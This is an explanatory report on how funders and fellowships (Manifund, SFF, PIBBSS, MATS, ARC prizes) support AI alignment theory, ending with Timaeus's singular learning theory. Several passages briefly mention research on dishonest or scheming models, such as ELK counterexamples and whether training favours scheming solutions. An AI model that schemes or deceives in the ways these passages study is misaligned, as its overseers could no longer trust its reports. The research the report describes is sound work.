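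The questions suited theorists from several disciplines. A learning theorist could examine which predictions about inductive biases hold in practice, and a statistician could estimate the chance of failures that never appear in tests. A complexity theorist could ask which problems are hard to solve but easy to check, a property that both debate and ARIA's gatekeeper depend on. Economists such as Bergemann and Morris could study when developers or models have an incentive to reveal abilities that an evaluator does not know about.

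Schmidt Sciences, however, wanted a larger share of oversight research to be experimental. In its agenda, the organisation describes most existing work on supervising superhuman AI as theoretical and argues that models are now good enough for researchers to test the proposed methods. This is a good argument for testing debate, since proofs alone cannot show how trained models will argue. Funders can therefore disagree about whether theory or experiment is neglected, even when they both want more variety.

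Schmidt Sciences had no equivalent of the dagger, but its application rules suited some theorists better than others. It listed vague methods, such as a promise to "explore" a subject, as a common weakness of proposals, and wanted concrete activities, experiments, analyses and baselines instead. A theorist with a definite conjecture can meet this standard by naming the special cases to try first. Applicants also had to explain what they would learn if the project failed, which is easy for a conjecture because a counterexample is a result. The rules are harder to meet for someone looking for the right definition of a goal, because most of that work is exploration.

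Schmidt Sciences did ask what a goal is, but in a form that researchers could investigate on existing systems. It used the word to mean what a model "reliably steers toward across contexts", and wanted to know when this idea predicts a model's behaviour and when simpler explanations do better. It did not list agent foundations as a separate topic, whereas Open Philanthropy had named the field but discouraged most people from proposing work in it.

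Such work can be close to the mainstream. In the previous round, Aylin Caliskan received $300,000 to study when and why language models reason towards a conclusion they already favour, as people often do (Tech Policy Lab, *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award*, 2026).

### The case for neglected approaches

In late 2023 AE Studio, an American software company that also does alignment research, argued for a portfolio of many unpopular approaches because it was uncertain which ideas would work. In a survey it ran the next year, most of the alignment researchers who answered doubted that existing work was on track to solve alignment before AI reached human level.

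AE Studio's best-known project, on "self-other overlap", borrows from neuroscience, where some researchers link empathy to similarities in how the brain represents oneself and other people. The company trained language models to process statements about themselves and about others in more similar ways, hoping this would make them less likely to deceive. The idea came from outside the mainstream, but the experiment used ordinary methods on current models.

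## How can a funder judge theory that may take years to pay off?

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set a high bar for some kinds of theory partly because its staff doubted they could tell good proposals from bad ones. No funder has a reliable way to do this yet. Most of the methods funders use either limit the harm from a wrong judgement or leave the decision to someone better able to make it.

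Researchers proposing an experiment can usually name a score it should improve, but a proposal to define deception mathematically has no such score and may produce nothing testable for years. Qualified reviewers are also scarce. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that distributes money from Open Philanthropy, explains in *Grantmaking* that "limited evaluation capacity" allows it to consider only researchers whom established experts have nominated. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the grant programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten, which covers far more than AI, funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some good ideas because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth.

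Funders also learn slowly from experience when most projects fail. Suppose one grantmaker picks projects with a 5 per cent chance of success and another picks projects with a 10 per cent chance. After 20 grants, the first has a 36 per cent chance of having no successes, and the second has a 12 per cent chance. Finding out which has better judgement would take many more grants and years of waiting.

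### How far do experts agree?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often experienced researchers agree about AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. *TASTE* compares each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who took no part in that researcher's discussion.

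Researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time before the discussions and 49 per cent afterwards, both close to chance. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68 per cent, only for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. These made up fewer than one in five of the comparisons.

Baig and colleagues built a test for AI models using only pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with that researcher's choice in 77 per cent of the 92 pairs. Even that figure is for unusually clear cases, and a funder also has to decide close ones.

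In *TASTE*, Claude Fable 5 was the best of the models tested and agreed with 60 per cent of the researchers' choices. The other models were near chance. A reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals. One of the paper's authors accepted that comparing the models with pairs of researchers would be fairer.

A model's assessment of a proposal can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, correctly identified only 5 per cent of unsound research proposals when given an ordinary prompt. A more aggressive prompt raised this to 56 per cent, but the model then correctly identified only 74 per cent of the sound proposals, down from 100 per cent.

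In the *TASTE* study's recorded discussions, about 37 per cent of disagreements came from misreadings, unclear text or ignorance of earlier work. Clearer proposals and more time would probably reduce these, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. More time might not settle another 44 per cent, which came from different expectations about what would work or different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count.

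All the proposals were for experiments, so the study gives only indirect evidence about theory. Mathematicians usually agree about whether a finished proof is correct, but a funder has to decide before the proof exists and guess whether the theorem will matter for real AI systems. Reviewers probably agree even less about that. Even when they do agree, they may be wrong, because reviewers with the same training can make the same mistake.

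### Ways of making the decision

Funders have tried at least seven ways round the problem, and several programmes combine them.

| Design | What the researcher provides | Who decides | When money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of problems | A proposal on a listed question | Expert reviewers | After review |
| Short first application | A page or two, then a full proposal if shortlisted | Reviewers, then a panel | After the full proposal |
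| Staged grant | A plan, then early results | The funder, twice | A little at first, the rest after a review |
| Prize | Finished work | Judges or an automatic score | After the work |
| Regranting | A short pitch, or only a conversation | One person with a budget | Within days, at best |
| Speculation grant | A full application to a later round | One person with a budget, then a panel | Within a week, at best |
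| Conditional payment | Evidence of a hire or a result | The funder | Once the grantee meets the condition |

If a funder writes a list of problems for another discipline, it can use reviewers from that discipline to judge the proposals. The Alignment Project's list had a section on economics. Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University won one of its grants for a project on misalignment and trust between people and AI, according to the school's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). Another economist can check whether their theorems are correct and new, but only someone who knows AI can judge whether the assumptions fit a language model. A list also can't include questions its writers haven't thought of, and the questions everyone has missed may be the most valuable.

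Short applications save applicants a lot of work. The Alignment Project asked first-stage applicants for at most 500 words on the problem and how they would solve it, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. If a full proposal takes a team two weeks, the roughly 700 teams that went no further saved about 27 years of work in total. But 500 words may be too few to explain an unfamiliar idea, and reviewers who don't understand it are likely to judge the applicant's record instead. The Alignment Project also asked for the team's five most relevant earlier outputs, which a newcomer to alignment may not have.

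### Staged grants

A funder can also pay for a year of work and then decide whether to continue. Suppose it gives twenty theory projects £150,000 each for the first year and finds that two deserve a further £3 million each. It would spend £3 million on the first year and £6 million on the continuations, or £9 million in total. Funding all twenty in full from the start would cost £63 million.

This assumes that the first-year review finds both good projects. The table also covers a review that misses half of the good projects and one that picks two projects to continue at random.

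| Method | Cost | Expected successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund all twenty in full | £63m | 2 | £31.5m |
| Perfect review | £9m | 2 | £4.5m |
| Review misses half the good projects | £6m | 1 | £6m |
| Review picks two at random | £9m | 0.2 | £45m |

Compared with funding everything, the review that misses half the good projects saves £57 million and loses one of the two successes. If the lost theory would have made advanced AI safe, the loss would far outweigh the saving. But £57 million would also pay for nine more groups of twenty projects, with about nine more successes. That would require another 180 equally promising projects and the people to lead and review them, and alignment theory is short of both.

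Running more rounds does not help if reviewers make the same mistake each time. Some theories have little to show until their third year, so reviewers judging them after the first year would reject nearly all of them in every round. Reviewers may also continue bad projects. If they continued one good project and three bad ones, the single success would cost £15 million.

If the review is worthless, staging costs more per success than funding everything, because the funder pays for twenty trials and learns nothing from them. But the review doesn't have to be much better than a lottery, in which each pick has a 10 per cent chance of being good. With two places to fill, staging becomes cheaper per success than funding everything once the reviewers' picks have about a 14 per cent chance. Judgement as weak as the *TASTE* researchers' might be enough, provided that a year's work reveals something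 a proposal does not.

Staged funding moves some of the risk from the funder to the researchers. In the example, at least eighteen teams lose their funding after a year, which may deter a mathematician from giving up a permanent job. The funder may also change its plans for reasons unrelated to the teams, as ARIA did when it stopped its £18 million machine learning competition.

### Prizes

A funder that offers a prize can judge the work after it is done. The researcher then bears the whole risk, so prizes favour people who already have an income. The AI Alignment Prize, which Paul Christiano funded in 2017 and 2018, ran into this difficulty. Mowshowitz and Slepnev reported in *Announcement* that the last round awarded four prizes totalling $20,000. One went to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for *Embedded Agency*, a well-known work in agent foundations. But LessWrong records that the four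 rounds attracted 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, and the organisers then ended the prize.

In the discussion of the results, several people doubted that the prize had caused much new work. One observed that every winner seemed either to work on alignment full time or to have enough financial support to concentrate on it. A winner replied that he had developed his first idea in his spare time while researching molecule design. Without the prize, another participant would probably have written an essay on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical research programme for alignment, much later or not at all. This person was reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem, and the prize made an essay seem worthwhile. So the prize produced some theory that a call for experiments would have missed. In 2023 the nonprofit ALTER offered $50,000 for the best contribution to the same agenda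 and said it might also offer winners a research job.

A defender of the prize argued that money for work that would have happened anyway is not wasted if it leads other people to expect future prizes. Somebody might spend six months on an idea if they trusted that a prize would still be offered when they finished. On this view, the organisers stopped too early, and a funder should commit to several years of prizes in advance. One of the organisers came to think that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring would help beginners more than a competition.

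Theorists can make prizes easier to judge by choosing problems where failure is easy to recognise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report honestly what it knows. In 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could withstand counterexamples. A judge can show that a strategy is flawed by finding one situation in which it would reward a dishonest model, which can take an afternoon instead of years. ARC received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, in 32 prizes of up to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The test is much better at eliminating bad ideas than at confirming good ones, since the judges may have missed a counterexample.

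ARC has since tried scoring theory automatically, through a contest it started in 2026. Entrants estimate how randomly generated neural networks behave by analysing their internal weights, within a fixed computing budget. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the prize money was more than $150,000 and the networks were to become four times as deep. A computer can rank the entries, but experts still have to decide whether a high score means anything, because somebody could win by tuning constants or by using AI-written code that nobody understands. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* therefore set aside $10,000 in one phase and $20,000 in the next for the method that most improves understanding, which ARC judges at its own discretion.

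### Regranting and speculation grants

Regranting relies on the judgement of one person who knows the field. Manifund (2026), a nonprofit platform for such grants, reported that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. It argued that "Many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." This is plausible for theory. A regrantor may have worked with an applicant for years, while a professional at Open Philanthropy in 2025 had to place tens of millions of dollars. This closeness is also regranting's main weakness, because people tend to know and trust researchers who think as they do. An outsider who knows no regrantors may do better with an anonymous application form.

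Manifund's evidence is a list of its best grants, chosen in hindsight. Only one of the six grants it described, to the nonprofit Timaeus, was for alignment theory. The recipients of the other five worked on AI consciousness, interpretability tools, a test of hazardous knowledge, journalism about China and evaluations of scheming.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, lets individual "speculators" approve grants quickly, and a panel reviews the applications later. By February 2025 it had about 40 speculators with about $20 million between them. They included Dalrymple, Omohundro and two of MIRI's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, so people who take theory seriously controlled some of the money. A speculator can approve a grant a week after the application arrives, while SFF's main rounds take six to eight months. Applicants must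 still complete the full form. Simplex, then two people working on computational mechanics, had $30,000 in speculation grants committed while it waited for the main decision.

If a speculator gives an institute $50,000 and the panel later recommends $80,000 in total, SFF pays the remaining $30,000. The institute keeps the $50,000 even if the panel recommends nothing.

The speculator's budget also changes with the panel's opinion. In SFF's own example, Alice starts with $200,000 and gives away $50,000. The panel later decides that this did as much good as $33,000 would have if every dollar had matched the round's most valuable one. Tallinn chooses how much to spend on refilling budgets, and in the example he pays three times the assessed value. Alice gets $99,000, which brings her budget to $249,000.

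An unusual idea has a better chance under this system than under a committee, because it needs only one supporter. If 40 speculators each read an application and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of backing it, the chance that at least one would back it is 87 per cent. Bad ideas that most speculators would reject also have a better chance. SFF reported that more than 95 per cent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant, so a speculator's support has become almost a condition of entry to the main round.

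Speculators who want bigger budgets have to predict what the panel will like. The panel meets within months, long before most theories have succeeded or failed, so a speculator who is good at spotting slow ideas may lose money to one who is good at predicting what will be fashionable. If the panel rewards successes but values harmful grants at no less than zero, a speculator could also gain from risky grants that do harm on average.

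### Did Manifund's grant to Timaeus grow 53-fold?

Manifund has tried to measure its regrantors' judgement. In August 2023 four of them gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026. Manifund asked what the early grant would be worth if it had bought shares in a start-up.

Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute in roughly equal parts. Manifund gave Timaeus only 20 per cent of the credit, in case Irving's reputation had done much of the work, and compared that share with the $599,700 that Timaeus had raised from all donors in 2023:

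$160 million × 20% = $32 million

$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

$143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

This is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting, so it concluded that the one grant would have paid for the whole programme.

The conclusion depends on the share of credit. If that share is 10 per cent, the return is about 27-fold and the grant is worth $3.8 million, less than the cost of the programme. At 50 per cent, the grant is worth about $19 million. The break-even share is just under 14 per cent.

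Manifund also assumed that Timaeus sold the same share of itself each year, but it left out dilution, which reduces early investors' share of a start-up when it sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20 per cent of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 investors would have kept 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, of their original stake. The return would then be about 27-fold and the grant would be worth $3.9 million. That would still be an excellent investment, but it would no longer pay for the programme by itself.

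A more basic problem is that money raised later is not evidence of scientific success. The 53-fold return would be the same even if singular learning theory turned out to be useless for alignment. A start-up's valuation is also a guess, but customers eventually test it by buying the product or refusing to, and Timaeus has no such customers. Coefficient Giving's grant was a forecast by another funder that faced the same difficulty in judging theory, and that funder may have relied partly on the reputation that earlier grants had helped Timaeus to build.

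The calculation does show that the regrantors spotted a group early that a much larger funder later wanted to support. They also acted quickly. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, said the money let the group start months earlier. But SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 that same autumn, so the work may still have happened without the regrant, but later.

Manifund wants successful early donors to have more influence over later money, and criticised what it called "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay. One commenter proposed that a large funder should repay any small funder that backed the same project first. This would give small funders a reason to move quickly and money for new projects, but it would also reward them for guessing what Coefficient Giving will like. A small funder that backed agent foundations, which Coefficient Giving has been reluctant to support, would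 rarely get its money back. The scheme could therefore produce more funders but less variety in what they fund.

### Payment on conditions

A funder that doubts its first judgement can promise money but hold some of it back until the recipient meets certain conditions. Coefficient Giving attached conditions to $52 million of Resolution's grant. A condition about hiring is easy to check and addresses a real shortage, since good theorists are hard to recruit. But an organisation that must hire one more senior researcher to receive a payment may lower its standards to do so, and a full team can still be working on a hopeless theory.

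Making payment depend on results causes more problems for speculative work. Suppose a mathematician agrees to prove a theorem by the sixth month and discovers in the third that she has been using the wrong definition. That discovery may be her most useful result of the year, but under a strict milestone she is paid only if she continues with the original theorem. Payment in arrears, which the Alignment Project normally used, also creates a cash-flow problem. A new organisation that spends £25,000 a month and is paid a month after reporting needs £50,000 of its own before the first payment arrives.

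Funders have reasonable answers to these complaints. A government department has to account for public money, and regular reports can expose a failing project before it spends its whole grant. The Alignment Project let shortlisted applicants settle the reporting schedule while developing their proposals, and its occasional advance payments could help groups with little cash. Milestones can also describe what a researcher will find out instead of what she will prove. For example, she might promise to test three definitions of deception against a list of difficult cases by the sixth month and report which ones work. Even if none does, she has met the milestone, and the funder knows more about whether to pay for the next stage.

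## What did fellowships for people from other disciplines add?

Fellowships let funders pay people from other disciplines before they have a research proposal. A physicist, biologist, economist or philosopher may know methods that alignment researchers lack, but usually can't tell from outside the field which alignment problems those methods fit. To find out, they need a salary, a mentor who knows the field and several months of work.

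The best-documented programme of this kind is PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Nora Ammann, who later went to ARIA, co-founded it and led it from 2021. Its first fellows started in the summer of 2022. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship has kept the old name.

### How PIBBSS works

PIBBSS mainly wants people who have a doctorate or are close to finishing one, but they don't need to have a project. For its winter 2026 cohort, it asked applicants for a CV and a short personal statement, and planned to use interviews to develop a proposal with each candidate and find them a mentor. This gives newcomers help before they have to defend an idea, whereas the Alignment Project gave expert help only to applicants it had already shortlisted.

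Fellows spend about three months on their projects. The 2022 cohort first took a six-week reading course on AI risk, then worked mostly remotely for $3,000 a month. PIBBSS brought the 2023 cohort together in Prague for six weeks and the 2024 cohort to London for the whole summer. In 2026 PrincInt offered $4,000 a month and help with housing for the summer programme in London. The winter programme, in Cape Town, pays $3,000 but also covers accommodation, workday meals and flights. MATS pays $5,000 a month plus housing, so somebody who could get into both might choose MATS instead.

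PIBBSS had 20 fellows in 2022, 18 in 2023 and 12 in 2024. It counted more than 73 alumni by mid-2026, which implies about two dozen more after 2024. It planned for about 20 fellows in Cape Town.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave the PIBBSS fellowship $239,000 in 2023, according to the grant notice quoted in Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)*. The 2024 cohort's funders included SFF and the Cooperative AI Foundation, but PIBBSS cancelled the closing retreat because it was short of money. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* records three more grants from Open Philanthropy in April 2025, totalling $1,686,290. These grants came from the field-building budget, not the technical research budget, so theory's share of the 2025 call for proposals does not include them.

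### Three fellows' projects

Gabriel Weil was an assistant professor of law when he joined the 2023 cohort. Tort law lets injured people sue whoever harmed them, but they can't collect from a company bankrupted by the disaster it caused. Weil proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took care, together with punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

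In an invented example, an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing £10 million of ordinary damage and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a £1 trillion disaster. The disaster's expected cost is £100 million. A court could make the developer face that cost by adding £10 billion to the damages if the ordinary accident happens, since 1 per cent of £10 billion is £100 million. Someone still has to estimate the chance of the disaster, and £10 billion would itself bankrupt many companies. The paper Weil published contributes to governance, which may give companies a reason to do alignment research but isn't alignment research itself.

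Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research in 2024 and studied sparse autoencoders, tools that split a language model's internal activity into "features". Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, and researchers can interpret it separately. Interpreting features separately is safest if they occur independently, in which case two features that each appear in 1 per cent of words will appear together about once in 10,000 words. Clarke found a heavy-tailed pattern, in which some features occur together far more often than independence would predict. Interpreting such features one at a time may miss what they mean in combination. Clarke brought the habits of an experimental scientist to a mainstream subject but apparently used no biological theory. In its review of the 2024 cohort, PIBBSS credited his scientific background with making the work rigorous.

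Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, used mathematics more directly. He worked on singular learning theory, which describes an idealised learner that weighs up all the possible settings of a model's parameters. The theory ranks regions of settings by their free energy, which is roughly

F = n × L + λ × log n + c,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error, λ measures the complexity of the solutions in that region, and c collects the remaining terms. A region becomes e times as probable for each unit by which its free energy falls.

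Suppose two regions fit 1,000 examples equally well, but λ is 2 in the first and 3 in the second. If c is the same for both, the first is 1,000 times as probable. If c is 3 units higher in the first, it is only about 50 times as probable. Liokumovich derived terms of the kind included in c, which matter most when data are limited.

But real networks do not learn by this idealised method. In 2023 another fellow, Guillaume Corlouer, simulated ordinary training on very small models with one or two dimensions. His results matched the theory in some cases but seemed to conflict with it in others, where training got stuck. More exact formulas for the idealised learner will help alignment only if somebody works out how it relates to ordinary training.

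### Where outside knowledge transferred

PIBBSS published a breakdown of its 2022 projects by subject. The numbers are approximate.

| Subject | Fellows | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 |
| Complex systems | 4 | 3 |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 |
| Experiments on current systems | 2 | 2 |

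Work on the first three subjects progressed most consistently, and about half of those projects gained momentum. Fellows could often keep using the vocabulary of their own fields. For example, a philosopher who studies decision theory already asks much the same questions as a researcher in agent foundations.

Work on the foundations of prosaic alignment was the hardest. A biologist who wants to apply evolutionary theory to the training of neural networks first has to decide what, if anything, in a network corresponds to a gene or a generation. Most of the successful projects came from fellows who already knew some machine learning, and PIBBSS admitted that it had not taught the others enough of it. Fellows could therefore apply their outside knowledge most easily to subjects that, as PIBBSS acknowledged, benefit alignment mostly indirectly.

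The organisers thought that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as their alternatives. Both groups had invested in the programme, and outsiders had little to check their opinions against because many fellows had not yet published anything. PIBBSS partly blamed academic incentives for this, saying they led fellows to aim for finished papers when a quick post would have exposed their ideas to criticism sooner.

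### A move towards language models

Ammann was not entirely happy with the research from the first two years. She had seen intriguing theories lead nowhere because no real-world evidence could correct them. From 2023 PIBBSS increasingly looked for theory that could make predictions about real systems. It required the 2023 fellows to submit three progress reports and present their work in public, and its organisers thought this produced more and better research. In January 2024 it began to employ some researchers for longer periods as affiliates.

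Judging by the published project descriptions, 5 of the 18 fellows in 2023 worked mainly on language models, compared with 6 of the 12 in 2024. The numbers are small, and a change of subject does not always mean a change of method. Aron Vallinder, for example, took ideas about how human cooperation evolves and tested them on groups of language-model agents playing economic games.

The trend worried Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS and gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund. He argued in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) that the field "needs a home for 'weird ideas'" and that a turn to mainstream interpretability would be a mistake. Ammann replied that she wanted 10 to 15 per cent of each cohort to do experimental machine learning, and would start to worry above 20 per cent. Lucas Teixeira, who had taken over the research side from her, said that novel concepts were still the central aim. He thought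 today's models were imperfect stand-ins for future ones, but useful for quick feedback.

Another commenter doubted that unconventional research would change much even if it succeeded. The leading approaches to alignment assume that AI will improve gradually, because this makes the problem much easier. The commenter expected companies to keep using those approaches unless someone found convincing evidence that the assumption is false, or a new method that works better even if it is true, and thought both unlikely. This is a serious objection to theory meant for worst cases, but a weaker one to work like Clarke's, which researchers can use on current models.

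PrincInt has since concentrated its own research on physics. Several former affiliates lead PIRAMID, an in-house group that applies physics to interpretability. The group draws partly on renormalisation, a set of techniques for finding which small-scale details still matter when a system is viewed more coarsely. Suppose 100 neurons each carry the same signal of 0.5 plus independent noise with a typical size of 1. The noise hides the signal in any single neuron, but averaging all 100 shrinks the noise to about 0.1, so the signal stands out. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope to use the idea of scale to give guarantees about worst cases. That is much harder, because a detail that averages out on ordinary inputs could still matter on an input that an attacker has chosen. Six of the paper's 12 authors work at PrincInt,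 and most of the others are university physicists.

### How much of MATS is theory?

MATS is much larger, with about 120 fellows in a cohort and three cohorts a year since 2026. Its theory track covers agent foundations, formal models of trust, the theory of interpretability, and AI welfare. MATS looks for people with strong mathematical skills and has found good candidates in mathematics, physics, philosophy and economics. In one stream, Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise study how an AI system could prove that its output is correct. In another, Abram Demski studies when one learner with limited reasoning power should come to trust another.

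A MATS fellow usually joins a mentor's existing line of research, whereas PIBBSS starts from what the fellow knows. A MATS stream is therefore partly a route to a job. ARC, for example, asks for fellows who might join its staff by September 2027 (MATS, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*). Kidd thought that MATS was far from ideal for training Connectors, who link theory to experiment, because they need 12 to 24 months and the main programme lasts ten weeks.

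MATS does not publish the number of theory places, but two sets of figures give a rough idea. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer of 2026 and 126 received offers. Thirty-six of those 126 (29 per cent) had expressed an interest in theory. But applicants could choose several tracks, and 107 had chosen the empirical one, so at least 17 had chosen both, and some of them probably ended up doing experiments.

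The list of mentors suggests a lower figure. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists about 60 streams for winter 2027. Six are in the theory track, and four of those are also in the empirical track. If every stream took the same number of fellows, about 12 of 120 places would involve some theory, and only about four would be in theory-only streams. One of the six streams is about AI welfare rather than alignment. A tenth of places is therefore a reasonable estimate for theory, though it may be too high.

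### Courses for mathematicians and other new programmes

Iliad, which organises conferences on alignment theory, began teaching mathematicians in 2026. Iliad's *Announcing* describes a month-long course in London, with sessions in April, June and August, for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Participants study learning theory, agent foundations, interpretability and debate, and Iliad pays for their travel and housing. Those who do well can go on to a three-month research fellowship, which Iliad runs with PrincInt. The two programmes grew out of a pilot residency that combined teaching with research. Separating them lets a mathematician find out in four weeks whether the subject suits her, before she or a mentor commits to three months of research. Iliad has also published the curriculum.

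Not every new fellowship favours theory. OpenAI announced a safety fellowship in 2026 and was "especially interested in work that is empirically grounded".

### What happened to the fellows

PIBBSS has not published how many of its fellows stayed in alignment. After the first summer, it estimated that the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20 fellows, but said it was too early to judge their careers. In later calls for applications, PIBBSS named organisations that fellows had joined, such as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but didn't say how many went to each.

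MATS has more data, but they are hard to interpret. In an earlier survey of its alumni, summarised by Longterm Wiki, 78 per cent of the 72 respondents were working on alignment. Only 46 per cent of alumni replied, which implies a total of about 157. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did.

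In a table of results from a 2025 survey, MATS reported that 83 to 100 per cent of respondents from each cohort worked at AI safety organisations, but its written summary gives a range of 50 to 80 per cent or more. The table also shows at least half of every cohort working at leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap heavily or some of the figures are wrong. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

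Neither programme has published how many fellows kept their original approach and how many moved to experiments on language models. A few careers show that people can keep their original approach. Nischal Mainali used geometric methods from neuroscience to study language models as a PIBBSS fellow in 2023, and now mentors a MATS theory stream with Andrew Saxe. Adam Shai, whose work on computational mechanics PIBBSS supported at an early stage, mentors another MATS theory stream. But programmes tend to mention their successes, so a biologist who returned to biology would not appear in these accounts.

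### Few posts to go on to

After a fellowship, people may have nowhere to use their new skills. Kidd observed that few employers in AI safety were looking for Connectors, and in its 2024 review PIBBSS listed support after the programme as one of the things it needed to improve. A professor like Liokumovich can return to a university post and continue the research there, but a postdoctoral researcher whose contract ran out during the fellowship has no post to return to.

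The programmes require many research posts for their size. If PIBBSS trains 40 people a year and half of them want a two-year research post, the field needs 40 such posts at any one time for this programme alone. Those researchers will then need permanent jobs.

Some organisations have begun to offer longer but still temporary positions. PrincInt and the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, advertised two-year postdoctoral posts on the mathematics of interpretability, paying 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. MATS has started a residency of 6 to 24 months, which is much closer to the time Kidd thought a Connector needs. The Cooperative AI Foundation offers its top-ranked doctoral students up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for up to three years, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

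Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and could employ people trained in theory, but it has decided not to train beginners. Its founders acknowledge that this may leave beginners with fewer opportunities. They call that effect unwelcome, partly because healthy sciences have usually depended on contact between generations to keep producing new ideas. They have asked for suggestions on how the field could create postdoc-like posts for younger researchers with their own agendas. One founder, Alex Holness-Tofts, is also a MATS mentor for winter 2027, in the track for people who want to start organisations rather than the one for theorists.

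## Which theory organisations were founded from 2023 to 2025, and who paid?

Some researchers founded their own organisations because few employers wanted theorists. Timaeus, Simplex and LawZero are the best documented of those that began between 2023 and 2025. Timaeus and Simplex each started with a handful of people and small grants, while LawZero started with $30 million and one of the world's best-known AI researchers.

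| | Timaeus | Simplex | LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | First funding August 2023, launch October 2023 | 2024 | Launch June 2025 |
| Research idea | Singular learning theory | Computational mechanics | An honest predictor without goals |
| Early staff | Six by early 2024 | Two | More than 15 researchers |
| First money | $143,000 from Manifund regrantors | A seed donation, and $30,000 promised by SFF speculators | $30m from several philanthropic donors |
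| Later funders | SFF, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Astera Institute | Gates Foundation, the Alignment Project, Canada and Germany |
| Late 2026 | Part of Resolution | Leads safety research at Astera | Independent, expanding to Berlin |

Three smaller groups also date from these years: Iliad, and Orthogonal and Dovetail, which both work on agent foundations.

### Timaeus and the size of a solution

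Timaeus began as a plan for a six-month project. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Stan van Wingerden and the mathematician Daniel Murfet asked for money on Manifund to find out whether singular learning theory could explain how structure forms inside neural networks. They had just run a summit on the theory, with about 40 people attending in person and 140 online, but they had no other funding. Manifund lists Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch as the four regrantors who backed them.

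The theory starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters can be equally accurate, while some of these solutions take up much more room than others. Imagine a model with a single parameter, w, that makes no errors at w = 0 or at w = 1. Close to those two points, its error is roughly:

near w = 1: error = (w − 1)²

near w = 0: error = w⁴

Suppose the data rule out any setting with an error above 1 in 10,000. The settings that remain around 1 run from 0.99 to 1.01, a width of 0.02, while those around 0 run from −0.1 to 0.1, a width of 0.2. A learner that treats all remaining settings as equally likely is therefore ten times as likely to end up near 0 as near 1, although both solutions are perfect.

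More data strengthens the preference. If the learner can rule out errors above 1 in 100 million, the widths shrink to 0.0002 for the solution at 1 and 0.02 for the solution at 0, making the solution at 0 100 times as likely as the other. Each width is proportional to the permitted error raised to the power λ, which is 1/2 for the solution at 1 and 1/4 for the solution at 0. This is the same λ that measured complexity in the free-energy formula. When researchers estimate it for a particular trained network, they call it the local learning coefficient. They nudge the network's parameters at random and record how much the error rises. A small rise means the solution has a lot of room around it.

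If researchers could measure how much room honest and scheming solutions take up, they would have some idea of which kind training was likely to produce. The theory does not imply that honest solutions take up more room, so training might turn out to favour scheming ones.

When the group started, nobody knew whether these quantities could be estimated in networks of a useful size. In its first progress report, Timaeus (2024) described accurate estimates for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. These networks are much simpler than language models, and mathematicians can work out the correct values for them independently.

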